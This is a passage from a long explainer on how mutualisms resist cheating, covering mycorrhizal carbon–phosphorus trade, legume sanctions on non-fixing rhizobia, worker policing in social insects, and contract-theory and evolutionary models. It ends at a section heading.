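About 70 per cent of plant species trade with arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which grow inside roots and extend fine threads into the soil. The fungi can provide up to 80 per cent of a plant's phosphorus. In return, the plant gives them sugars and fats containing about 6 per cent of the carbon it fixes, according to *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth* (Bisot, Oyarte Galvez and colleagues, 2026). The fungi cannot live without a plant, but one fungus can connect to several, whereas bacteria in a nodule depend on a single root. A plant also usually houses several fungi, so both sides may have other partners.

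In *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis*, Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues (2011) tested whether plants and fungi each favour their better partners. They grew barrel medic with three closely related fungi, one of which, *Glomus intraradices*, shared phosphorus more readily than the other two. They gave the plants carbon dioxide containing a heavy form of carbon and found that more of it reached the RNA of *G. intraradices* than that of the other two. MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi* describes the experiments further.

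That result alone could mean the plant favours one species of fungus for some reason other than phosphorus. The team therefore grew roots and fungi in dishes with separate compartments, where they could change what one partner had to offer. *G. intraradices* received more carbon from the root when it had extra phosphate to trade. A less generous fungus, *G. aggregatum*, did not, apparently because it stored much of its phosphate in long chains that the plant could not use. Both fungi also gave more phosphorus to roots that had more sugar.

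Kiers and colleagues concluded that the plant cannot "enslave" the fungus, because each partner has some control over the other. Alastair Fitter of the University of York, who took no part in the work, also rejected the widely accepted view that the plant controls the symbiosis, in The Scientist's *Fair Trade at Plant Roots*.

Other experiments have found much more uneven exchanges. In 2012, Florian Walder and colleagues grew flax and sorghum together with a shared fungal network. The flax supplied little carbon but got most of the phosphorus and nitrogen that the network delivered, while the sorghum supplied much more carbon and got little in return. If the fungus rewarded the plant that gave it more carbon, the sorghum should have received more of the nutrients. But the sorghum's growth hardly suffered, so giving up the carbon may have done it little harm.

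*Mycorrhiza governs plant-plant interactions through preferential allocation of shared nutritional resources* suggests that control depends on which plants share the fungus. If all the plants depend heavily on fungi, they supply plenty of carbon, and the fungus may benefit more than they do. If none depends much on fungi, the fungus receives little carbon but still has to supply nutrients, because it has no other way to live. When both kinds of plant share a network, the more dependent kind benefits more.

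Soil can also affect how much phosphorus plants get from fungi in return for carbon. In Lekberg, Jansa and colleagues (2024), *Carbon and phosphorus exchange rates in arbuscular mycorrhizas depend on environmental context*, blanketflower got more phosphorus for its carbon in soils with more phosphorus, but grasses growing alongside it did not. Fungi also passed proportionally more phosphorus to plants in communities from phosphorus-rich soils, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

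Experiments give mixed evidence that plants favour better fungi. Bunn, Corrêa and colleagues, in *What determines transfer of carbon from plants to mycorrhizal fungi?* (2024), looked for experiments that had given the same plant two or more fungi. The plant sent more carbon to the fungi that delivered more nutrients or improved its growth more in eight trials, but not in seven others. Even in those eight, the better fungi may have drawn more carbon because they were larger or more active. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure all the carbon each fungus uses, including what it breathes out, and nobody had done so.

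The review found better support for competition between suppliers. In three of the studies, fungi delivered more nutrients when they shared a plant with a more generous fungus than when they had it to themselves. This resembles the market of snakes and shadowbirds, where a bird grows a longer tail only if it has a rival. The plant may also limit a fungus that supplies little in ways other than cutting its carbon. In one study, it seemed to do so by activating defence genes.

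The most detailed measurements of the trade so far come from Bisot and colleagues. Earlier work usually measured the exchange once, at the end of an experiment, but Bisot's team used a robot to photograph fungal networks about every two hours and worked out the width of each thread. They used a network's volume to estimate how much carbon it had used to grow, and its surface area to estimate how much phosphorus it could absorb and pass on. They checked the phosphorus estimates against direct measurements. Over about 100 recordings, the phosphorus that reached the root was, on average, roughly proportional to the carbon the fungus received. Different strains of fungus on the same host traded at about the same rate.

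The steady rate of exchange could mean that each side adjusts its supply to what it receives, but a bigger network both uses more carbon and absorbs more phosphorus, so the two would tend to rise together without either side responding to the other. Each dish also held only one fungus, so the roots had no better partner to switch to. We therefore learn more from these results about the terms of trade than about what happens to a cheat. Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, even propose that the mutualism can last without partner choice.

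Fungi may also be able to make plants more dependent on them. Plants can take up phosphorus directly through their roots, and a plant that gets enough this way has no reason to give carbon to a fungus. In the model of *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance*, such a plant supplies less carbon, the fungus responds by supplying less phosphorus, and the trade can collapse. If the fungus can restrict the plant's direct uptake, the plant has to keep trading. In the model, this restriction preserves cooperation that would otherwise end, even though it may look like exploitation.

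### Why workers eat one another's eggs

In bees, wasps and ants, unfertilised eggs develop into males, so a worker that has never mated can still have sons. Her colony will raise them unless another member of the colony removes the eggs, as other workers often do. The usual explanation for this behaviour starts with how closely those workers are related to the males.

A worker shares half her genes with her own son and, on average, a quarter with her brother, the queen's son. Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen mated with, because workers with different fathers are only half-sisters. If the queen mated with n males who fathered equal numbers of workers, the average is

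1/8 + 1/(4n)

If the queen mates with one male, a worker's relatedness to her nephews, the sons of other workers, is 0.375, compared with 0.25 to her brothers, the queen's sons. Her relatedness to her nephews falls to 0.25 if the queen mates with two males and 0.15 if she mates with ten. A honeybee worker would do best to have her own sons raised, but because honeybee queens mate with many males, she is better off with the queen's sons than with those of other workers. Each worker therefore gains by eating eggs laid by the others.

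Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher confirmed in 1989 that honeybee workers police each other's egg-laying. The two researchers put worker-laid and queen-laid eggs into the same colonies, and workers removed the worker-laid eggs much faster.

Workers may also police each other because egg-laying by workers can make the colony less efficient. Workers that lay eggs do less work, and their eggs may take the place of others that the colony would have raised. Suppose a colony whose queen mated once could raise 90 of the queen's sons. To a worker, they are worth 90 × 0.25 = 22.5. If worker reproduction disrupted the colony so much that it raised fewer than 60 of her nephews instead, they would be worth less than 60 × 0.375 = 22.5, and she would do better to stop the others from laying, even though she is more closely related to their sons. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues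 that biologists had largely neglected this loss of efficiency. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), a summary for general readers, presents efficiency as an important reason for policing, alongside relatedness.

The carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus* doesn't easily fit either explanation. According to *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, its workers destroy worker-laid eggs in large colonies but not in newly founded ones, though relatedness is the same in both. Efficiency doesn't easily explain the difference either, because worker reproduction would do the most damage in a small colony. However, workers in young colonies don't seem to lay eggs, so policing may be unnecessary there.

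It is not certain that these ants are policing. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* points out that workers are very unlikely to lay while they have a fertile queen. Even without one, they took about 60 days to lay their first eggs, and between 32 and 58 per cent of the groups laid none in 160 days. The ants may destroy any egg that smells unfamiliar, which would protect the colony from strange eggs and only look like a defence against cheats. The honeybee experiment is harder to explain this way if workers accept unfamiliar eggs from other colonies' queens but remove eggs laid by workers.

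### Does policing make workers stop laying?

When a worker eats another worker's egg, she removes one of a cheat's offspring. Policing does more for the colony if it also discourages workers from laying. If other workers eat nine out of ten of a worker's eggs, each egg is worth a tenth as much to her, and she may do better to spend her time raising the queen's brood.

In 2006, Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this by comparing the honeybee with several species of wasp. They found that fewer workers laid eggs in species where policing was more effective. Relatedness alone could not explain the pattern. If workers refrained from laying out of concern for their kin, fewer should lay where workers are more closely related, but in colonies with a queen, more did. In colonies that had lost their queen, where workers no longer policed one another, more workers refrained from laying in the species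 with higher relatedness.

The comparison covers only a few species, and they may differ in other ways that affect egg-laying. But the change after the queen's loss supports the claim that policing, and not just kinship, keeps most workers from laying. It also suggests that a well-policed colony can look peaceful because cheating no longer benefits the cheats, even if its members would readily cheat without policing.

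### Who pays to police?

When a worker spends time looking for eggs, only she loses that time, but the whole colony benefits, so each worker has a reason to leave the job to others. The same problem arises whenever enforcement is a shared benefit, including when many people would have to monitor an AI. In 1995, Steven Frank published a model that shows when selection favours policing despite this problem.

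Frank's model starts with a group in which members compete for shares of a common product. Each member competes with effort z, the group's average effort is z̄, and competition reduces the total product to 1 − z̄. A member's fitness is its share multiplied by the total:

(z/z̄) × (1 − z̄)

A member that competes harder gets a larger share of the group's output but reduces the total. Under selection, competitive effort settles at z = 1 − r, where r is relatedness within the group, counting each member as part of its own group. At r = 0.25, members compete with an effort of 0.75 and the group produces only a quarter of what it could.

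Now let each member put an amount a into policing, at a cost of c to itself per unit. The group's average policing, ā, removes that fraction of the competition, and members divide the corresponding fraction of the product equally. Fitness becomes

(ā − ca + (1 − ā) × z/z̄) × (1 − (1 − ā) × z̄)

Starting from a group without any policing, selection favours it if

c < 1 − r

Policing spreads less easily among close relatives because they already hold back, which leaves little competition to suppress. This is true even though close relatives might be expected to be the most willing to make sacrifices for the group. At r = 0.9, policing spreads only if c is below 0.1. At r = 0.25, it can spread as long as c is below 0.75.

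Suppose c is 0.5 and r is 0.25. Policing then increases until it removes 40 per cent of the competition. The group's product rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and a member's average fitness rises from 0.25 to 0.32 after accounting for its share of the policing. Members also stop restraining themselves, and their effort in the remaining competition rises from 0.75 to 1, so policing replaces self-restraint as well as adding to it.

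But free-riding is still a problem in the model. In a group of 20 unrelated members, r is 0.05, because each member makes up a twentieth of its own group. Policing can still spread at c = 0.5, but it stops once it has removed about a tenth of the competition, because each member bears the full burden of its own policing and gets back only a small part of the benefit. If policing were less of a burden, at c = 0.05, the same group would end up removing about 95 per cent of the competition.

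Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, found the same two opposing effects in genetic models. For a given amount of competition, selection favours costly policing more strongly when group members are more closely related. But members of less related groups compete more with each other, which increases the benefit of policing, so these groups can end up with more policing. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* explains that repressing competition helps because members can then raise their own fitness only by making the group more productive.

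Honeybees avoid much of the problem because policing takes little effort. A worker can eat another worker's egg in passing, while the worker that laid it loses an offspring. A male cleaner fish that chases a cheat benefits because the chase improves his own next meal. A client that swims away from a bad cleaner may only have to find another.

A plant that starves a nodule doesn't face this problem either, because it keeps the carbon it saves. But the symbiont has little protection when a single host is in control. Rhizobia cannot retaliate when a legume cuts their oxygen, as Discover magazine pointed out in its coverage of the fungal experiments, though they have some bargaining power in Akçay and Simms's model.

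Two-sided exchange can restrain both partners if each can find another partner or hold out long enough for the other to suffer from the lost exchange. A fungus fed by only one plant has little leverage. Control by a group doesn't require outside partners, but it does require that most members gain more from stopping one another's cheating than from cheating themselves. That can change quickly. When a colony loses its queen and cannot replace her, the workers have no more of her eggs to protect, and their own sons become the only offspring the colony can still produce.

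## Are these responses punishment, or a side effect of a partner's poor performance?

Honeybee workers would have little reason to eat one another's eggs if no worker ever laid any, but a plant would gain by starving a weak root or dropping a spoiled fruit even if no partner cheated, because its carbon is limited. Plants grow fewer roots in barren patches of soil than in fertile ones, which cannot deter anything because soil does not evolve. They also shed flowers and fruit after frost, drought or insect damage.

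A plant may respond to a nodule that supplies no nitrogen as it would to infertile soil. Megan Frederickson of the University of Toronto made this comparison in the Harvard Gazette (2010), and likened a helpful partner to a patch of sunlight. On this view, plants already put resources where the return was best, and symbionts evolved to provide a good return, rather than plants evolving to reward and punish their symbionts.

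### What contract theory adds

Frederickson had just made this case with the economist Glen Weyl and two other biologists. *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* (Weyl et al., 2010) used the theory of employment contracts to distinguish partner fidelity feedback from punishment.

An employer often cannot see how hard people work, only what they produce. If the employer expands the productive workshops and closes the others, everyone has a reason to produce, and the employer doesn't have to judge anyone's effort. This corresponds to feedback. Punishment, in this theory, means identifying who shirked and dismissing them even when keeping them would be more profitable. The loss has already happened when the shirking is discovered, so the threat works only if the employer is committed to carrying it out.

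Suppose a nodule has supplied almost no nitrogen for a week, and keeping it for another week would take carbon worth 5 units. If it will supply nitrogen worth 2 units in that week, the plant does better to cut it off, whatever caused the failure. If the nodule has recovered and will supply nitrogen worth 8 units, a plant that responds to the nodule's prospects keeps it and gains 3 units, while a plant that punishes past failure cuts it off anyway and loses that gain.

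Using a model, Weyl and colleagues found that costly punishment was unlikely to evolve from scratch. The first plant to punish would lose its 3 units without deterring any cheats, because no bacteria would yet have evolved under the threat. Weyl and colleagues also argued that the published results on legumes and yuccas fitted feedback rather than punishment.

### A dispute that is partly about a word

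Toby Kiers, Ford Denison, Atsushi Kawakita and Allen Herre replied in *The biological reality of host sanctions and partner fidelity* (2011) that many hosts deal with several symbionts at once, and that imposing a sanction need not leave the host worse off. They saw sanctions as an efficient way to divide resources among partners of different value, with harm to poor partners as a side effect.

In *Reply to Kiers et al*, Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011) agreed with both points. Plants consist of modules, such as flowers and nodules, and can respond to each one separately. The model could include this without changing its results. Weyl and colleagues had already made the same argument about efficient division, but had called it feedback.

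This explains an apparent contradiction with Stuart West and colleagues' models, in which feedback could support only a little nitrogen fixation. In those models, feedback benefited all of a plant's nodules, but Weyl and colleagues' feedback goes to the nodule that fixed the nitrogen. By the definition given earlier, a plant that cuts the supply to one poorly performing nodule is imposing a sanction, whether or not the plant loses anything. Most of what Weyl and colleagues call feedback in legumes is therefore a sanction.

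They also disagreed about some of the biology. Weyl and colleagues pointed out that the argon experiments rely on soybeans being unable to detect nitrogen gas directly. If soybeans can detect it, the experiments might show only how a plant responds to air that lacks nitrogen. The later pea experiments avoid this problem because the plants grew in ordinary air, where they still kept the non-fixing mutant's nodules small.

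### Could sugar simply flow to the busiest nodules?

The plant may not need a rule for telling good nodules from bad. Sugar moves from the leaves to the tissues that use it, called sinks, and a tissue that uses sugar faster draws more of it. If fixing nitrogen uses a lot of sugar, good nodules would automatically receive more.

Defenders of sanctions reply that a bacterium using carbon for its own growth is a sink too. Suppose two nodules each use 10 units of carbon. The bacteria in the first spend 6 on fixing nitrogen and 4 on growth, and those in the second spend all 10 on growth. A pure source–sink system would supply both nodules equally, so the bacteria that fix no nitrogen would have two and a half times as much carbon for their own reproduction. Something must therefore tie the plant's supply of carbon to the nitrogen it receives.

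The soybean results are also evidence against a pure source–sink system. The plant had been letting less oxygen into the nodules in argon than into the others, but when given plenty of oxygen, those nodules respired about as fast.

A sceptic could answer that the plant's own cells in a nodule need nitrogen to grow. A nodule without nitrogen would then have less plant tissue drawing sugar, however much carbon its bacteria used. The nodule's carbon supply would therefore depend on its nitrogen, which would penalise cheats even if no mechanism had evolved to do so.

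### Which observations could separate the accounts?

Weyl and colleagues stress that showing that cheats do badly is not enough to establish punishment, because both accounts predict it. A mutant bacterium that cannot fix nitrogen will not become useful later, and a flower full of moth eggs will yield few seeds. A plant that responds only to future returns would therefore abandon both, just as a punishing plant would.

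One proposed test is to see what happens when a plant can get nitrogen from the soil using fewer resources. If the response is feedback, the plant should shut down good nodules as well as bad ones. The fertiliser experiments on *Lotus japonicus* and barrel medic fit this prediction. Conditional sanctioning in peas also looks like selection for the best return, since a plant that always punished poor service would have punished the intermediate strain whatever the alternative.

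These results make costly punishment unlikely in legumes, but a more direct test would use a partner that has performed badly and then recovered. Researchers could keep a nodule in argon until the plant began to cut its supply, then return the nodule to air. If the plant responds only to the nitrogen it receives, it should restore the supply once the nodule provides nitrogen again. If the plant kept restricting a nodule that was working well, that would suggest punishment, unless the argon had done lasting damage.

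Pricking a yucca flower with a pin can make the plant drop it, even though no moth has laid an egg there. Weyl and colleagues' side sees this as evidence of a general response to damage. Shou replies that it does not rule out a response to cheats as well. If yuccas did evolve a way to detect something specific to cheating moths, the signal would probably act through the existing mechanism for dropping damaged flowers. A fairer test would compare equally damaged flowers with and without eggs.

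Shou also argues that the same event can be both partner choice and feedback. A whole yucca directs resources away from the larvae of bad moths and towards those of good ones, which is partner choice in Shou's broad sense. A single flower doesn't distinguish between the larvae inside it. If they do too much damage, the flower fails and they die with it, which is feedback.

Feedback of this kind can work without any recognition. Shou describes an experiment with three engineered strains of yeast. One needed the nutrient adenine and released another, lysine. Its partner needed lysine and released adenine, while a cheat took lysine and released nothing. Lysine was equally available to partner and cheat, yet on a solid surface the two helpful strains grew together into tall mounds and left the cheat at the edges. When the researchers kept mixing the cells, the cheat won. In a legume, nodule walls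 can have the same effect as distance between the yeast cells, because they keep the benefits of good service near the strain that provided it.

### Did cheats cause sanctions to evolve?

In *Rethinking mutualism stability* (2013), Frederickson reviewed yuccas, figs and legumes and considered three ways that hosts' responses to poor partners could have arisen. Cheats might have spread first, with selection then favouring hosts that responded to them. Hosts might instead have adapted to differences in partner quality that had nothing to do with cheating, such as those caused by the environment. Or their responses might have existed before the mutualism did, in which case cheating never benefited the partner. Frederickson doubted that cheats had selected for sanctions in any of the three systems, because cheats seemed too uncommon.

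However, cheats would also be uncommon if sanctions worked. Among the actively pollinated figs in Panama, wasps without pollen were rarer where sanctions were stronger. The rarity of cheats today is therefore weak evidence of how common they were when the response evolved.

The figs also provide some evidence against a purely general response. If trees abandon figs without pollen only because those figs contain no seeds worth feeding, they should do so whether their wasps pollinate actively or passively. But the two passively pollinated species did not abandon them.

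The stability of a mutualism depends less on the origin of a host's response than on its effect. The condition for deterring cheats, qs > c, does not depend on why the host responds. Even if yuccas first dropped damaged flowers because of beetles, dropping them would still kill the eggs of a moth that did similar damage.

A response's origin does affect what happens when circumstances change. A response with other uses can persist when cheats become rare, unlike the choosiness in Foster and Kokko's model. But a response that evolved to deal with one kind of damage may miss a cheat that doesn't cause it. Frederickson adds that responses that predate the partnership could explain why only some lineages became hosts, since species that already had them would have been better able to form a stable partnership.

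### Do poor partners gain by being poor?

Whether cheats are common depends on how cheating is defined. *Cheaters must prosper* (Jones, Afkhami and colleagues, 2015) proposed that a change in an organism's behaviour is cheating only if it raises the organism's fitness above the average for its kind and lowers its partner's fitness below the average for the partner's kind. The paper reviewed some of the best-studied mutualisms and found many poor partners but very little evidence that any of them met this standard.

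Bean rhizobia show that a freeloader can contribute less than its neighbour and also do worse. Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating*, disabled a gene that the bacteria need to make Nod factors, the signals that get them into a root. The mutant formed no nodules alone. When mixed with a normal strain, it got into about 30 per cent of the nodules, but there it was only about a tenth as abundant as the strain whose signals it had used.

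A second version of this mutant could revert to normal. After 30 days outside a nodule, fewer than 3 per cent of the bacteria had reverted. In nodules where the mutant had been the only strain, about 98 per cent had reverted. The bacteria therefore did better making the signal than not, unless a normal strain was there to help them enter the nodule.

Another of Ling and colleagues' mutants, which could not fix nitrogen, comes closer to being a cheat. They reported that it had an advantage over the normal strain inside nodules, and that nodule size did not depend on which strains the plants had received. But they examined the nodules after only 30 days, when a non-fixing strain looks successful in peas too, so only a later count could show whether the advantage lasts.

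In *Widespread fitness alignment in the legume–rhizobium symbiosis* (2012), Maren Friesen concluded that most ineffective rhizobia are defective rather than cheats. Of 80 mutations in rhizobia, 19 reduced the fitness of both partners and 4 increased it for both. Two helped the plant while harming the bacterium, and none helped the bacterium while harming the plant. Natural strains showed a similar pattern. In five experiments that tested them against a reference strain, how well a strain competed for nodules correlated with how large its host grew, with a coefficient of 0.65.

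Mutations made in a laboratory often just break something, so we may learn little from them about the mutants that succeed in nature. Among natural strains, the fitness of plants and bacteria may be correlated because their interests align or because plants impose sanctions. In the second case, good strains do well because plants favour them, and bacteria would benefit from cheating if there were no sanctions.

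In *Selection for cheating across disparate environments in the legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2014), Stephanie Porter and Ellen Simms removed part of this effect by giving each plant only one strain, so it could not favour a better one. Less cooperative rhizobia consistently had higher fitness across contrasting environments, but legumes that gave their bacteria less did not do better.

Akçay and Simms had predicted this result for bacteria that differ in how hard they bargain. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a thriving plant automatically rewards its helpers. A strain that is alone on a plant receives all of that feedback, so helping should have brought the greatest benefit in this experiment.

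Porter and Simms's result is consistent with Friesen's if rhizobia would gain by cheating but plants usually prevent it by comparing strains. However, most of the studies in Friesen's review paired legumes with rhizobia they had not evolved alongside. If the fitness of the legumes and rhizobia was aligned anyway, the plants' responses were probably not adaptations to those particular strains. They could still be older, general responses that work on almost any poor nodule.

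Evidence from wild bacteria suggests that cheating can succeed for a while. The Molecular Ecologist's *Microbial mutualists parted ways with this host plant* (2020) describes a study of bacteria that live with *Acmispon strigosus*, a small Californian legume. Mutations have repeatedly produced strains that do not help the plant. These strains spread briefly and then disappear from around it, as they would if the plant controlled its partners well. But the researchers collected bacteria near the legume's roots, so they could have missed strains thriving elsewhere in the soil.

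In yuccas, cheating seems to be rare for a different reason. Segraves, Althoff and Pellmyr (2008) found that pollinating moths seldom attempted it, and concluded that pollinators probably do not often evolve into cheats. Their results suggest that to become cheats, pollinators mainly need to be able to lay eggs successfully in fruit, rather than emerge as adults at a different time of year.

### A trade that may need no enforcement

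Many models of mutualism assume that whatever one partner gives, it loses. Grasso and colleagues dropped this assumption in their 2025 model of a plant and a fungus. Each needs both carbon and phosphorus, and whichever it has less of limits its growth. The plant is good at getting carbon and the fungus at getting phosphorus. If their sizes are X and Y, their growth in each step is

plant: the smaller of αX + εY and (1 − γ)X

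fungus: the smaller of (1 − ε)Y and βY + γX

where α is how well the plant gets its own phosphorus, β is how well the fungus gets its own carbon, γ is the share of its carbon that the plant gives away, and ε is the share of its phosphorus that the fungus gives away.

Suppose the plant and the fungus both start at size 1. The plant gets little phosphorus by itself (α = 0.1), and the fungus gets no carbon by itself (β = 0). The plant gives away 40 per cent of its carbon, and the fungus gives away 40 per cent of its phosphorus. The plant then has 0.5 units of phosphorus and 0.6 of carbon, so it grows by 0.5 and has carbon to spare. If it gives only 30 per cent, it has 0.7 units of carbon but still grows by 0.5. The fungus, however, grows by 0.3 instead of 0.4, so it has less phosphorus to share in the next step. After two steps, the plant reaches size 2.21 if it gives 40 per cent each time,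 but only 2.17 if it gives 30 per cent. Withholding carbon harms the plant as well as the fungus, so it does not count as cheating.

Grasso and colleagues simulated the evolution of this trade for 231 combinations of α and β, without partner choice or sanctions. A stable mutualism evolved in 66 per cent of them. In another 8 per cent, the relationship alternated between mutualism and parasitism, and 25 per cent had no stable outcome. These percentages are for a grid of possible values, so we cannot infer from them what proportion of real partnerships would be stable. The standard for stability was also lenient, since a combination could count as stable if just one of 36 simulations stayed near the same terms of trade for 500 generations.

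The outcome depended mainly on how much the partners needed each other. A stable mutualism always existed when neither partner could get its own scarce nutrient at more than 75 per cent efficiency, and never when either reached 95 per cent. Even among dependent partners, some starting points led to extinction. For instance, when a fungus was taking phosphorus from a plant, the plant could stunt the fungus by taking carbon from it that the plant did not need. Each gained in the short term by weakening the other, and the damage escalated until one or both died out.

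This may help explain the history of these partnerships. Arbuscular fungi cannot get carbon without a host plant, and many plant lineages have kept them for more than 400 million years. Other root fungi descend from ancestors that could probably feed on dead matter, and their partnerships seem to have appeared and disappeared repeatedly.

The model also pairs one plant with one fungus for ten rounds of trade, and neither can leave. In the formula from *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, this is the case R = 1, where a symbiont's return depends entirely on its own help. Real plants usually house several fungi, and Grasso and colleagues accept that this could destabilise the trade. They also do not dismiss partner choice as unimportant, since it might have evolved later, in partnerships that were already stable because each side gave away what it could not use.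 Rhizobia have no such surplus, because the carbon they burn to fix nitrogen could have gone into their own growth and storage.

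## How do cheats avoid being caught or punished?

Sanctions deter a cheat only when its chance of detection (q) times its loss if detected (s) exceeds what it saves by not helping (c), or qs > c. A cheat can therefore benefit from cheating by lowering q or s, or by raising c.

### Sharing a nodule with a good strain

Legumes direct their sanctions at nodules, so a strain that fixes no nitrogen might escape by sharing a nodule with one that does, which biologists call piggybacking. Each infected plant cell contains only one strain, and the two strains occupy separate parts of the nodule, so the plant could still prevent this by feeding only the cells that supply nitrogen and letting the others die. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether legumes do this.

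The clearest evidence that cheats do avoid punishment comes from *Spatio-temporal control of mutualism in legumes helps spread symbiotic nitrogen fixation* (Daubech, Remigi and colleagues, 2017), a study of the legume *Mimosa pudica*. The researchers gave the plants equal numbers of two bacterial strains that differed only in a fluorescent marker and in *nifH*, the gene that Westhoek and colleagues disabled in their pea experiments. With a million bacteria per plant, only about 3 per cent of nodules held both strains. When the researchers raised the dose to ten billion and changed how they grew the plants, the figure rose to about 20 per cent.

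After 14 days, the shared nodules contained similar numbers of each strain. After 35 days, they contained about 80 times as many fixing bacteria as non-fixing ones. A dye that stains dead cells showed that the non-fixing bacteroids had died while the fixing ones in the same nodule were still alive. Sharing a nodule therefore did not protect the non-fixing strain, which did at least as badly as when the two strains were in separate nodules. There, the fixing strain's advantage reached about 28 to 1.

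In comments published with *Spatio-temporal control of mutualism in legumes helps spread symbiotic nitrogen fixation*, the journal's reviewers thought that partner fidelity feedback could also explain the result. A plant cell full of non-fixing bacteria may do badly, and the bacteria inside it may do badly as a result. Under either explanation, the strain that fails to fix nitrogen bears the loss.

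Similarly, Regus, Quides and colleagues (2017) reported that in shared nodules of *Acmispon strigosus*, the small Californian legume, and *Lotus japonicus*, plant cells housing an ineffective strain broke down sooner than cells housing a good one. Another experiment on *A. strigosus* paired good and ineffective strains in nine combinations. The ineffective strain always did worse inside a shared nodule, but some lost less than others, so a strain's own competitiveness may matter as well as the plant's response.

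In peas, by contrast, Underwood and colleagues found no sign that the plant starves only the non-fixing strain when it shares a nodule with a fixing strain. They examined 21 nodules that each contained both strains. If the plant had starved only the non-fixing strain, that strain should have had fewer bacteroids and smaller undifferentiated bacteria, the ones that can return to the soil. Four weeks after the plants received the bacteria, the two strains had similar numbers of bacteroids, and their undifferentiated bacteria were about the same size. At five weeks, some shared nodules looked healthy throughout. In others, plant cells had burst, but cells with the fixing strain were as likely to burst as cells without it.

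Sharing a nodule with a fixing strain only partly protected the non-fixing strain, because the peas treated a shared nodule much like one with a mediocre strain. Shared nodules had more bacteroids than nodules with only the non-fixing strain but fewer than nodules with only the fixing strain, so the fixing strain did worse by sharing.

### How much does sharing help a cheat?

If a plant punishes a shared nodule as a whole, the penalty does nothing to separate the strains inside it. Only the other nodules do that. Suppose a fraction m of each strain's bacteria live in shared nodules, where both strains lose the same amount. Sanctions then deter cheating only if

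(1 − m)qs > c

With the earlier values of q = 0.9, s = 0.5 and c = 0.3, the left side is 0.44 when 3 per cent of the bacteria share a nodule and 0.36 when 20 per cent do. Cheats do better than cooperators once more than a third of the bacteria share. At the rates of sharing biologists usually report, piggybacking would weaken these sanctions but not defeat them.

Nodule sharing may be common enough in alfalfa to matter more. Checcucci, Azzarello and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed Nodule Infection in Sinorhizobium meliloti–Medicago sativa Symbiosis*, gave alfalfa seedlings AK83, a natural strain that fixes no nitrogen, along with one of two good strains. Between 27 and 100 per cent of the nodules they examined contained both strains. Plants with both strains fixed nitrogen at about the same rate as plants with only a good one, so Checcucci and colleagues suggest that the good strain masks the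 bad one. Masking would lower q, because the plant would have no shortfall to detect. Peas do respond to a shared nodule, but less severely, so sharing lowers s.

The evidence for masking is modest. The comparison of nitrogen fixation used only three or four plants per treatment, so it could easily have missed a moderate decline. AK83 was also less abundant than its competitor in many of the shared nodules, though it did well in some. Because AK83 differs from the good strains in many genes, its success or failure in a nodule may have little to do with nitrogen.

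Brar, Bilodeau and colleagues (2025) reported a more direct escape, also in alfalfa. In *Non-nitrogen-fixing Sinorhizobium meliloti can escape sanctions in indeterminate alfalfa nodules*, they concluded that non-fixing bacteria can avoid sanctions in the plant's nodules and grow there as parasites. These nodules are "indeterminate", meaning that they keep growing at the tip. Bacteria that can still reproduce multiply just behind the tip, away from the older tissue where bacteroids fix nitrogen.

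Some of these non-fixing strains may not be pure cheats. Plants produce nitric oxide in nodules, which can harm the bacteria there. *Exploring the cooperation between nitrogen-fixing and non-fixing alfalfa rhizobia* suggests that inefficient strains with an enzyme that breaks down nitric oxide may protect the efficient strain beside them, and so help the plant indirectly.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

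Legumes probably differ partly because bacteroids can reproduce in some but not in others. The table also includes a soybean study by Agtuca, Stopka and colleagues (2020) that compared the chemistry of the two parts of a shared nodule.

| Legume | Can its bacteroids reproduce? | What happened to the poor strain in shared nodules |
|---|---|---|
| *Mimosa pudica* (Daubech and colleagues) | About a fifth can | It fell to about one-eightieth of the good strain's numbers |
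| *Acmispon strigosus* and *Lotus japonicus* (Regus and colleagues) | Yes | Its plant cells broke down early |
| Soybean (Agtuca and colleagues) | Yes | Its part of the nodule had much the same chemistry |
| Pea (Underwood and colleagues) | No | The plant treated both strains alike |
| Pea (*Managing Friends and Foes*) | No | It took up less space, unless aphids had attacked the plant |
| Alfalfa (Checcucci and colleagues) | No | It was often less abundant, but did well in some nodules |

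When a plant kills its own cells around a non-fixing strain, it removes many of the strain's potential descendants if the bacteroids can reproduce. In peas and alfalfa they can't, and only the undifferentiated bacteria reproduce. *Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti* adds that the plant cannot judge undifferentiated bacteria by how much nitrogen they supply, because none of them fixes nitrogen, whatever their strain. A plant that attacked every bacterium that supplied no nitrogen would also destroy the descendants of nitrogen-fixing strains.

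Soybeans don't fit this explanation, since their bacteroids can reproduce, yet Agtuca and colleagues found no clear chemical difference between the two parts of a nodule. But the strains may still leave different numbers of descendants, which nobody counted in that study.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement too. In mimosa, the 80-fold gap opened between the second and fifth weeks. Underwood and colleagues counted the bacteria in pea nodules after four weeks, when even a fully punished nodule still has its undifferentiated bacteria. A later count might have shown a difference. The burst cells are harder to explain by timing, because by five weeks the peas were clearly punishing some shared nodules and the damage was the same for both strains.

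Neither explanation accounts for the two pea studies. *Managing Friends and Foes* measured how much of a shared nodule each strain occupied, while Underwood and colleagues counted cells, so a strain could have filled less of the nodule without having fewer cells. The plants' health may also matter, since aphids weakened the peas' response within nodules but not between them. Researchers could settle the question by taking both measurements on the same nodules until the nodules break down.

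Plants of the same species vary in how well they select good bacteria. *Genetic variation in host selectivity* (2026) compared two lines of barrel medic. Both had more of the beneficial strains in their large nodules. The line with larger and more variable nodules had more scope to reward good strains, but it was less selective. A strain that is punished on one plant might therefore escape punishment on its neighbour.

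### Getting in ahead of better partners

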